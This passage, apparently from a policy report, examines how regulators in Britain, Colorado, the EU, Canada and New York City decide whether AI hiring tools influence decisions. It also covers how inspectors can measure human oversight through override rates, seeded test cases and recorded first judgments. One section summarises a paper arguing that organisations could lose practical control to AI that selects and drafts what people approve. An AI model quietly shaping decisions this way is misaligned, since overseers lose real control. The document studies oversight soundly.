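Ordinary software can record all three. The employer could then rebut the presumption, and the evidence it needed depended on the definition. Under the "trifling" definition, it could show that the recruiter had recorded her judgement before seeing the output, had never looked at the output, had decided against it, or had applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade. Under the "substantial" definition, it had to show that she had analysed substantial other information, that this information supported the outcome, and that she had the knowledge and authority to decide. A log can show that a judgement was recorded before the output appeared, but it can't show the quality of an analysis.

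When nobody can tell whether the recruiters in case D were paying attention, the presumption puts the burden of proof on the employer. Normally, an inspector could not use thousands of matching approvals to show that the system had influenced any decision. Under the presumption, those approvals are sufficient unless the employer has kept evidence to the contrary. Employers can arrange their work to produce such evidence, which an inspector who arrives a year later has no way to do.

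The drawback is that a good system and a careful recruiter will often agree without influencing each other. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that it wanted the presumption narrowed to the statutory standard. The Act allows the department to write presumptions, so the dispute is over how much the agreement between person and machine can prove.

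A second draft, in October, set a standard closer to California's but kept a rebuttable presumption, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes one of the draft's examples, in which a tool scores employees for promotion and a manager interviews all of them and reads their files. Colorado would still presume that the score influenced the decision. In California, the tool would probably fall outside the rules if the manager understood the scores and could depart from them.

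The draft also made the employer responsible when a staffing firm's tool produces the shortlist. In the SCHUFA case, the court instead placed responsibility on the company that produced the score. The employer knows what its recruiters did with the shortlist but may need the staffing firm to explain how the tool worked.

Colorado adopted its rules on 19 November 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), a tool may materially influence a decision under these rules if the decision-maker reviews its output, if the output filters or organises what she considers, or if the tool makes the decision without meaningful human involvement. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. xAI, an AI company, is challenging the law in federal court and has 28 days after the rules were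 adopted to ask for an injunction, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

### Tests of function

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, which mostly spares an inspector the question of what the recruiter thought. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems have duties that range from technical documentation to human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies if it is intended for one of four kinds of task:

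- **A narrow procedural task**, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- **Improving the result of human work that is already complete**, such as polishing the language of a finished letter.
- **Detecting patterns in earlier decisions**, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- **Preparing for an assessment**, for instance by translating or indexing files.

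A system that profiles people cannot use any of these exemptions. Profiling here means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will perform at work. A tool that ranks applicants by suitability does this, so it stays high-risk even if the recruiters read all 10,000 applications in full.

An inspector can learn much of what this test requires from the provider's instructions and marketing, and from samples of the output. These sources do not show when a recruiter uses a system for a purpose they do not describe. A general chatbot may have no recruitment purpose until a recruiter pastes in 50 CVs and asks for the best ten. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. But enforcing this requires someone to discover the pasted CVs, which may be on a private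 account.

The exemptions have not yet been tested in recruitment. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed the deadline. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers, so an inspector does not need to distinguish support from replacement to know whether it applies. Departments then rate each system's impact on a four-level scale. At the upper two levels a person must make the final decision, and the inspector has to find out whether a person really did.

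### The tests applied to one employer

The table applies all four regimes to the employer with three recruiters, as if each covered it. The entries for Britain are based on the ICO's draft criteria, and those for Colorado on the Colorado Act and published accounts of the adopted rules. "Covered" means within a regime's scope, which under the AI Act means high-risk.

| Case | Human involvement (UK) | Weight (Colorado) | Function (EU AI Act) | Canada's definition |
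|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Spell-checker | Outside: a recruiter has already decided | Outside: the Act excludes spell-checking by name | Outside: it only improves a finished letter | Outside: it assists the writing, not the judgement |
| B. Summaries | Outside if the recruiter really assesses the applicant | Probably outside if the tool only summarises | Probably exempt as preparation, unless it profiles | Covered: it assists the judgement |
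| C. Ranking | Outside for the 1,920 applications that recruiters read; probably covered for the other 8,080 | Covered: the ranking filters what recruiters consider | Covered: it profiles applicants | Covered |
| D. One-click approval | Depends on what the recruiter does before clicking | Covered: the recruiter sees a recommendation and follows it | Covered: it profiles applicants | Covered |
| E. Automatic rejection | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
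| What a verifier must know | What a person did with each application, and when | Whether the output reached the recruiter, how it affected the outcome and what else she used | What the system is for, and whether it evaluates people | Whether the output assists whoever decides |

All four regimes agree on the two easy cases, the spell-checker and automatic rejection, but differ on the three in between.

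In case C, the British answer is different for the applications the recruiters read and the 8,080 further down the pile that they did not. The person who chose where to stop reading never assessed those 8,080 applicants, which weakens any argument the employer might make that a human was involved because a person chose that point. The ICO's hospital example also weakens it, because sorting patients by urgency there is already a decision. An inspector therefore could not give the employer's system as a whole a single classification under the British test.

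Colorado's proposed presumption also distinguishes between applicants, but it draws the line in a different place. If the system recommended rejecting someone and the recruiter agreed, the presumption applied because the outcome matched the recommendation. If the system recommended an interview and she rejected the applicant anyway, the presumption did not apply, though the recommendation might still have influenced her in some other way. The AI Act applies in the same way to every applicant because it classifies the system.

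Under New York City's test, the answers would be different again. In case C, the ranking was the only factor for the 8,080 applicants whose applications nobody read, so the law covers the tool. In case D, the law covers a recruiter who merely clicks, but it may not cover one who reads the file and gives her own assessment more weight than the recommendation.

The tests that are easiest to verify therefore take the least account of how carefully people work. Under the AI Act and Canada's definition, an inspector can settle cases C to E without interviewing a recruiter, but an employer whose staff study every file falls into the same category as one whose staff click every two seconds. The British test separates these employers, as a rule against rejection by AI alone should. It also gives employers a reason to involve staff, because real involvement takes the decision out of scope. However,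 an employer gets the same exemption if it can make it look as though staff who only click have read the files.

### Summaries that recommend nothing

Case B is the hardest for every regime except Canada's, because a summary can influence an outcome without containing anything that looks like a verdict. Suppose an applicant worked as a nurse for twelve years, then spent two years looking after her father while completing a specialist course. One summary could begin "twelve years' nursing experience, recent specialist training". Another could begin "has not worked as a nurse for two years" and leave out the course. Neither contains a false statement, a score or a recommendation. A recruiter with less than three minutes per application might well invite her after reading the first summary but reject her after reading the second.

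Colorado's Act excludes tools that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information", but only "for human review of administrative processing". That limit is odd. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner paraphrases it as human review "or" administrative processing, which makes more sense and would make the exclusion much wider. As written, the exclusion might not cover a summary that helps to choose between job applicants, since a hiring decision is hardly administrative processing. A separate exclusion covers summaries for human review and isn't limited to administrative processing, but it applies only if the system produces no score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome.

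The August proposals from the Colorado Department of Law defined an "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion by the system. "Weak candidate" would be an inference under that definition. "Has not worked as a nurse for two years" is an objective fact, and leaving out the course is not a statement at all. The second summary could therefore decide the outcome and still fall outside the law. The department noted that the output of an excluded tool cannot "materially influence" a decision in the legal sense, so an inspector would never get as far as assessing how much the summary affected the decision.

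The AI Act has a similar difficulty. Summarising a CV looks like preparation for an assessment, which is one of the Act's four conditions for exemption, and the wording suggests that meeting any one of them is enough. But a tool that picks out whatever bears on the applicant's suitability has begun to evaluate her, and it may be profiling. A provider could describe the same feature as "condensing the CV" or as "highlighting relevant strengths", and the two descriptions could lead to different legal categories.

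Under the British criteria, more depends on what the recruiter does. If she opens the full CV and takes it into account, a selective summary does little to reduce her involvement. If she reads only the summary, she may have the authority, training and time to disagree with it, but she has no way of learning about the course it left out.

An inspector can at least check whether the recruiter saw anything besides the summaries. One factor in Colorado's "trifling" proposal was whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the system's output, and recruitment software may record whether she opened each CV. If she opened none, she knew only what the summaries told her about the applicants, whatever the law calls the tool. Opening them all would have given her the chance to notice the specialist course, but the inspector cannot tell from the record whether she had already made up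 her mind from the summary.

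## Can the human share in a decision be measured?

In case D, recruiters approve the system's recommendations with a click. To find out how much they contribute, an inspector could compare the actual outcomes with those that would have resulted if the recruiters had accepted every recommendation. The human share in a set of decisions is the extent to which the two sets of outcomes differ. If the system made recommendations for 10,000 applicants and the recruiters changed the outcome for 400 of them, the human share is 4 per cent.

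The definition is counterfactual, because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The comparison is easy in case D, since the software stores each recommendation beside the outcome. In case C, where the system ranks the applicants, the human share depends on whether the inspector counts invitations or applicants. Suppose the employer has 200 interview places for 10,000 applicants, and the recruiters fill 150 from the top 200 in the ranking and 50 from further down. Accepting the ranking would have changed 50 of the 200 invitations, a human share of 25 per cent. It would have changed the outcome for 100 of the 10,000 applicants (50 who gained a place and 50 who lost one), a share of 1 per cent. Both figures are correct, but an employer would prefer to report the higher one.

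The definition measures people's effect on the outcomes, not their effort. A recruiter who studies every file and agrees with the system every time has a human share of zero. An inspector could also measure the AI's share, which is how far the outcomes would have differed if the recruiters had worked without AI. The two shares need not add up to 100 per cent. If the recruiters and the system would have reached the same 10,000 verdicts independently, removing either one would change nothing, so both shares are zero.

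### Override rates and catch rates

In case D, the human share equals the override rate, which is the share of all AI outputs that the reviewer changes. A low override rate is consistent with either a careless reviewer or a good system. Suppose the recruiters change 2 per cent of the recommendations. If the system is right 98 per cent of the time, they may have corrected every error. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, they have let through at least 18 of every 20 errors.

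Some researchers still use agreement as a measure of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured the bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. On that measure, a participant who follows good advice looks more biased than one who ignores it. The British data protection regulator proposed a more careful test in a 2019 blog post. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, the regulator wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

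A little algebra separates the good reviewer from the bad one. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and let *f* be the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. She changes *e·c* of all outputs because they are wrong and (1 − *e*)·*f* in spite of their being right, so:

**Override rate = *e·c* + (1 − *e*)·*f***

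Suppose the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time. A careful recruiter catches 60 per cent of its errors and wrongly changes 1 per cent of its correct outputs. The table compares her with a colleague who changes 4 per cent of outputs at random.

| Out of 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong | Careful recruiter | Random recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 300 | 20 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 95 | 380 |
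| All outputs changed | 395 (3.95%) | 400 (4%) |
| Errors left after the review | 295 | 860 |

The two recruiters have almost identical override rates, but the careful one removes about two fifths of the 500 original errors, while her colleague adds 360. (The figures assume only two possible outcomes, so changing a correct one always produces an error.) A review reduces the number of errors only if it corrects more than it introduces, which means *e·c* must be greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*. If a reviewer wrongly changes 1 per cent of correct outcomes, as the careful recruiter does, she must catch more than 19 per cent of the errors to reduce their number.

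An inspector cannot work out the catch rate from the override rate alone. Even if she knows that the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, an override rate of 4 per cent fits any catch rate from zero to 80 per cent. The override rate also falls when the system improves. If the system's error rate drops to 1 per cent and the careful recruiter works as before, her override rate drops to 1.6 per cent, which could look like laziness. A rule requiring an override rate of at least 3 per cent would penalise her, but a recruiter who never read a file could comply by changing every thirtieth recommendation.

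The catch rate is hard to measure in recruitment because someone must first decide which outputs are wrong, and an employer seldom learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The employer could use a narrower test, such as whether a recommendation contradicts the advertised requirements or overlooks something in the file, but that leaves out most questions of judgement. Much of the evidence on catch rates comes from radiology, where a biopsy or later scans can settle whether a patient had cancer.

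### How many errors do people catch?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume, without examining whether it is true, that people can do the oversight. He argues that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do.

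In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested the assumption on 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
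|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect the share of errors each group caught, and even the most experienced group missed more than half. But every reading came with a suggestion, so the study cannot show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated and that the percentages do not carry over directly to practice.

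A more recent experiment included unaided readings. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues had ten readers examine mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to describe the same study and gives the readers' median experience as 14 years. The test set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median reader detected 71 per cent of these cancers without AI but only 39 per cent with it.

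In the 14 cases where the AI wrongly marked healthy tissue as suspicious, the same readers did better with it than without it, correctly clearing 39 per cent compared with 21 per cent. They were evidently not just following its suggestions. The danger came from what the AI failed to mark, and the equivalent in recruitment is a good applicant whom the system ranks near the bottom. The experiment was a small pilot, and everyone did the unaided round first, so the order may have affected the results.

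Experience gave more protection against false AI findings in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave 19 "unremarkable" ratings out of 30 without AI and 7 with it. Very experienced readers gave 19 such ratings both times.

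In the experiment closest to the employer's situation, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each of 1,526 scenarios, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. The researchers had checked that the competing work histories were about equally good, and signalled race through names and membership of student and ethnic associations. The design gave each participant four scenarios: one without AI, one with a simulated AI that had no racial preference, and two in which the AI favoured one racial group.

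Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group up to 90 per cent of the time. Participants who thought the recommendations poor or unimportant could still be swayed, and previous hiring experience made no evident difference. Because the candidates were about equally qualified, an inspector could rarely have identified any single choice as a mistake. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared many choices, so a recruiter could have a perfect catch rate and still pass on the system's preference for one group.

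Other studies found much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 per cent of cases and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9 per cent. However, the cadets were at least as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice. In the terms of the formula, they were better at resisting errors but made no fewer wrong changes.

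*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many earlier participants had no reason to review the advice properly. However, Dratsch and colleagues found the bias in radiologists, who are also experts, which is evidence against this being the whole explanation. A recruiter has the expertise, but with thousands of files to get through, she also has a reason to hurry.

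Software design also affects how many errors people catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. In case D, approving a rejection takes one click. If declining it requires typing a reason and finding another form, the employer has lowered the catch rate, and an inspector can discover this by trying both options.

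### Seeded cases

Since catch rates vary so much with the task and the people, an employer cannot use one from a study of radiologists. It can measure its own with seeded cases, which are test cases with a known wrong AI output, placed among real ones. Airport security already uses this method. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. For the recruiters, the inspector could invent a nurse who meets every requirement, attach a recommendation to reject her, and check whether they catch the error.

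A small number of seeded cases can expose a recruiter who clicks without checking. If her catch rate is *c*, the probability that she misses 20 seeded cases in a row is (1 − *c*)²⁰. This is 5 per cent when *c* is 13.9 per cent, so an inspector who sees her miss all 20 can say with 95 per cent confidence that her catch rate is below about 14 per cent. At two and a half minutes per case, the test takes her 50 minutes. Measuring a good recruiter's catch rate precisely takes more cases. If she catches 12 of the 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent, and narrowing that range to between 53 and 67 per cent would take about 200 cases.

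The planted errors also need to resemble the system's real ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, studies a similar problem in software security, where one AI model writes code and another checks it. The probability that an error gets past both is the product of their average failure rates only if they fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same material, more errors get through. Ghanem expresses this as:

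**Errors that escape = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance**

The covariance is positive when the cases that the first party gets wrong are also the ones that the second finds hard to check.

Recruitment could easily work this way. Suppose half the applicants have conventional careers and half have unusual ones. The system is wrong about 1 per cent of the first group and 9 per cent of the second, an average of 5 per cent. A recruiter misses 10 per cent of the errors about conventional careers and 70 per cent of those about unusual ones. If the inspector spreads seeded errors evenly over both groups, she will measure a miss rate of 40 per cent and expect the recruiter to miss 200 errors among 10,000 applications. The recruiter will actually miss 320, because most of the system's errors concern unusual careers. He catches 36 per cent of the system's errors, compared with 60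 per cent of the seeded ones.

Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the recruiter's miss rate on the system's own errors by the recruiter's miss rate on independently seeded errors. Here the ratio is 64 divided by 40, or 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that the recruiter and the system fail independently. To calculate it, the employer needs a sample of the system's real errors, which someone has to find by reading complete files.

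Seeding also makes errors more common, which can make reviewers more alert than usual. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more as the thing they are looking for becomes rarer. He said about 0.4 per cent of North American women at breast screening have the disease. In Chen's test set, 40 of the 60 cases were cancers. An inspector who wants a realistic catch rate should therefore spread 20 seeded cases over a month rather than present them in one afternoon.

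An employer can game the test by choosing errors nobody could miss, such as a recommendation to reject a surgeon for lacking a medical degree that appears on the first line of her CV. It can also warn the recruiters. Even without a warning, they can learn to recognise invented applicants, who may have no phone number or earlier correspondence. An outside body could write the cases and keep them secret, but it would need the employer's help to get them into the software and a way to stop a planted recommendation from affecting a real person.

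### Judgments recorded first

Another method is to hide the AI's output until the recruiter has recorded her own verdict. She then sees the output and may change her mind. In Ghanem's terms, a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. This procedure keeps at least her first verdict independent.

It also supplies both counterfactuals from the start of this section. Suppose a recruiter judges 500 applications in this way and disagrees with the system about 60. After seeing its recommendations, she keeps her own verdict in 15 of those cases and switches in 45. The final outcomes differ from the system's in 15 cases, so the human share is 3 per cent, and from her unaided judgments in 45, so the AI's share is 9 per cent.

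The 45 switches cannot all be counted as automation bias, since the system may have been right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone abandons a correct first judgment for a wrong AI output. When there is no first judgment, researchers have to use a rougher test. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) counts automation bias whenever a trainee radiologist's answer matches the AI's deliberately wrong suggestion. That count includes trainees who would have made the same mistake alone.

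The reasons for a switch matter too. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists assessed mammograms, reassessed them with AI, and explained any change. When they changed the rating, some had noticed a finding they had overlooked, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Similarly, a recruiter who switches because the system pointed out a qualification on page two has used it to support her own decision, but if she switches because it is usually right, she has come closer to letting it decide.

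A recruiter can fake a first judgment without reading anything. If the system recommends rejection for nine applicants in ten, she can enter "reject" for everyone and agree with it 90 per cent of the time. If she then switches to "interview" for the remaining tenth, she appears to have judged each applicant herself and sometimes changed her mind after seeing the system's recommendation. She could also paste the CV into a private chatbot before recording her first judgment. One of Colorado's August proposals would have given employers a reason to create such records, as a way to rebut the presumption of influence.

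Seeded cases can catch the recruiter who always enters "reject", because she will reject the invented nurse before any recommendation appears. Using the method on a random sample also saves time, but the recruiter can see when the output is missing and may read those files more carefully than the rest.

### Time per application

The simplest check is whether the recruiters had enough time to do what the employer claims. The estimate of just under three minutes per application assumed that they did nothing but read. If each of the three has 140 hours a month after meetings, time off and letters, they have 420 hours for 10,000 applications, or about two and a half minutes for each. Ten minutes of careful review for every application would take 1,667 hours. An inspector can refute an employer's claim to have done this from the payroll, without opening the application files.

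An average of two and a half minutes per application does not prove that the review was careless. The recruiters could spend one minute on each of 8,000 applications that plainly fail the requirements and more than eight minutes on each of the other 2,000. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had less time, four minutes for five CVs, so the results may overstate what would happen at the employer.

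The time a recruiter spends on a decision cannot show whether they thought independently. A 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women while cameras tracked their eyes. AI support changed where they looked and made them more accurate, but there was no evidence that it changed their reading time. In Chen's experiment, readers with AI support detected cancers that the AI had missed at a rate 32 percentage points lower than unaided readers. When looking at those cancers, they rested their eyes on each point for 0.54 seconds on average, compared with 0.56 seconds unaided, a difference too small for any office software to register.

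Longer decision times can even indicate more AI involvement. Chen's readers spent a median of 25 seconds on images without AI marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more, presumably because they had to look at the marks.

Time is the easiest of the three measures to fake for a single application, but the hardest to fake in total. Recruiters can keep files open while they do something else, or the software can hold back the "reject" button for two minutes. But if the recorded reading times add up to 900 hours and the payroll shows 420, something is wrong with the records. The employer could still count the hours of staff who review nothing, so an inspector needs to know who worked on the applications as well as how many people the employer had on staff.

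### Influence before the decision

All these measures work best when the AI produces a verdict that a person can accept or reject. In case B, it produces only a summary of each CV. The override rate is undefined because there is no verdict to override, and a person who accepts every summary must still choose whom to interview. Yet a summary that omits a nurse's recent specialist course may determine the outcome of her application.

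Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that catching errors depends on the overseer's ability, her means to intervene and whether the errors are detectable. Someone who reads only a summary cannot detect what it omits. Edit records can also mislead an inspector. If the AI drafts an assessment of an applicant and the recruiter rewrites half the sentences, the software will record heavy editing even if she never questioned the conclusion.

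*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that the most likely way for people to lose control to AI in large organisations is to keep the formal right to decide while losing the practical capacity to govern. That capacity depends on information, so it can pass to whoever selects the documents, prepares the options and writes the drafts. This happens without anyone planning it, because approving a polished draft takes little effort and reconstructing the evidence behind it takes much more.

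Niu takes the pattern from Chinese imperial history. In the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who began as messengers gained the power to decide which reports reached the emperor first. They could influence his decisions without forging anything, for example by delaying a famine report until after he had approved a military campaign. In the Ming dynasty, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document, and the emperor approved it or wrote his own. He had too many documents to write his own replies very often. The Ming emperor resembles the recruiters in case D, and an inspector could at least count how often he rejected a draft. The Tang emperor is closer to a recruiter who sees only the top of a ranking. Even if he had overruled half the reports he received, he might not have learned about the ones that came too late.

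The paper gives the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a modern example. The tax authority's algorithm classified some families as likely fraudsters, partly based on dual nationality, which subjected them to strict enforcement and debt collection. Officials still had the authority to review individual files, but according to Niu the classification created a presumption of guilt that was practically impossible to overcome.

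The statistical evidence in *The Chancellor Trap* is much weaker than its argument. Niu used 80 observations from ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024 to test whether countries that put more public services online were less likely to have an AI failure recorded in a public database of incidents. They were, but the main estimate missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. A second version met the threshold but used only 48 observations from six countries. Among countries with recorded failures, putting more services online had no clear relation to the number of failures.

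None of these data concern individual decisions, summaries or overrides. The database depends on public reports, so a country with few entries may have few failures or may hide them well. Niu acknowledges that the data cannot separate the two explanations and calls the exercise a "plausibility probe". Niu chose the historical cases to illustrate how control can shift, so they do not show how often it does. Experiments such as Chen's, where readers missed more cancers when the AI did not flag them, support the argument better.

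An employer could measure the influence of summaries directly with an experiment. It would have two recruiters independently judge each application in a random sample. In some pairs, both recruiters would read the full CV. In the rest, one would read the full CV and the other only the summary. The first group is necessary because recruiters disagree even when they read the same thing. If they disagree about 10 per cent of applicants when both read the CV and 20 per cent when one reads only the summary, the summaries are probably changing decisions. With 200 applications in each group, a gap of that size would be unlikely to arise by chance, though a gap of four percentage points easily could.

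This test estimates the effect of summaries in general but cannot identify the applicants who lost an interview because of one. Identifying them requires knowing what the system left out. Niu proposes that systems record the material they found but excluded, with a standard reason for each exclusion, so that a reviewer can look for patterns. In case B, the record might show that summaries regularly omit courses taken during a career break. It would not show that a recruiter missed a course on the ninth line of a summary because they stopped reading at the third.

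## How reliable are organisations' own reports of their AI use?

Regulators can't watch every recruiter, so many rules on AI use start with the employer's own account. The employer examines its recruitment process and applies the law's scope test to decide whether the process is covered. If it decides that the law applies, it publishes or files whatever is required, and otherwise it usually reports nothing.

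This self-classification makes sense because the employer knows best how its recruiters work. But outsiders see only the result, and a careers page that doesn't mention AI may belong to an employer that uses none, one that has misread the law or one that is ignoring it.

### What an employer's silence can mean

Under New York City's Local Law 144, each employer judges whether its hiring tool influences decisions enough to be covered. If the tool is covered, the employer must publish its yearly bias audit and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) tested how much of this information a job applicant could find. In October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students searched for the documents of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and 11 employers had published both.

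The law applies only to employers that use a covered tool, and nobody knows how many of the 391 did. The share breaking the law could therefore have been anywhere from zero, if only the 18 that had published the required audit used such a tool, to about 95 per cent, if all 391 did.

The study introduced the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell a violation from a case the rule does not cover. The term describes what the public knows, not whether the employer has complied.

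The study gives seven possible explanations for an employer's silence, only some of them innocent. An inspector would need different evidence for each.

| Why an applicant finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No | Contracts, invoices and interviews with recruiters |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool | How much the output counts in its decisions |
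| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong | The same |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool | The date of first use |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it is still using the tool | The auditor's client records |
| It sends the notice by email or post | Not by doing so, though it must still publish the audit | A test application |
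| It has published the documents where few people would look | Arguable | The address of the page |

The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers send only to applicants. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, also emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law, and its website showed applicants no sign of this change.

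The 23 replies do not prove that the law did not apply, because the employers were judging themselves. Some companies in the study stated on their websites that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools. The law could still apply to them, because it also covers tools whose output counts for more than any other single criterion. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool, so the 18 audits are not a reliable count of covered employers either.

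Some employers also appear to withhold bad results. The audits report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 warrants investigation. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fell below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

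Employers may have reason to hide a low ratio even though Local Law 144 does not forbid one, because publishing it could give evidence to someone suing under federal discrimination law. According to the study, the theoretical maximum fine for breaking the city's law is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a federal case could cost far more. A lawyer might reasonably advise the employer to risk the fine. If employers withhold low ratios, the published audits could all be accurate and still make hiring tools look fairer than they are. However, the study could not rule out other explanations, such as measurement errors.

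*Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it, which would give employers less discretion. The European Union takes a similar approach, classifying systems by their function. The change would also help applicants, who may now encounter the same tool at two employers but have legal protection at only one.

### Employers that misjudge their own process

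The students could see only what employers had published. Britain's ICO had better information because employers described their recruitment processes to it. Its *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that agreed to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions.

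According to the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the employers generally described their tools as decision support because a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

One of the ICO's case studies shows how an employer can misreport its use of AI in good faith. A tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can read every candidate's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores. In practice she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. An employer that used its training manual to answer a questionnaire would report that a person reviews every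 candidate.

An employer that mistakenly thinks it only uses AI for decision support will not expect to need the legal safeguards for automated decisions. The ICO's chapter *Key findings* reports that this is why employers had not put these safeguards in place. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, which they could build on.

The findings come from voluntary engagement, and the ICO states that it did not conduct an audit or investigation. It gives no figures for "most" or "many", names no employers or tools, and did not study what happened to applicants. The sample could understate or overstate the problem. Employers that agree to talk to a regulator may be more careful than others, but the ICO was also looking for major employers and platforms whose use of automation might pose risks. The evidence shows that employers can misdescribe their own processes,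 but not how often they do.

The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process with the right safeguards* (2026) reports that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates, and that they have committed to act on its recommendations. These commitments are also self-reports until someone checks whether the organisations have kept them.

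Some employers are open about automation. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals reported automating rejections entirely. Some respondents may have been thinking of fixed screening rules, such as rejecting anyone without the right to work in Britain, which the ICO does not treat as automated decisions.

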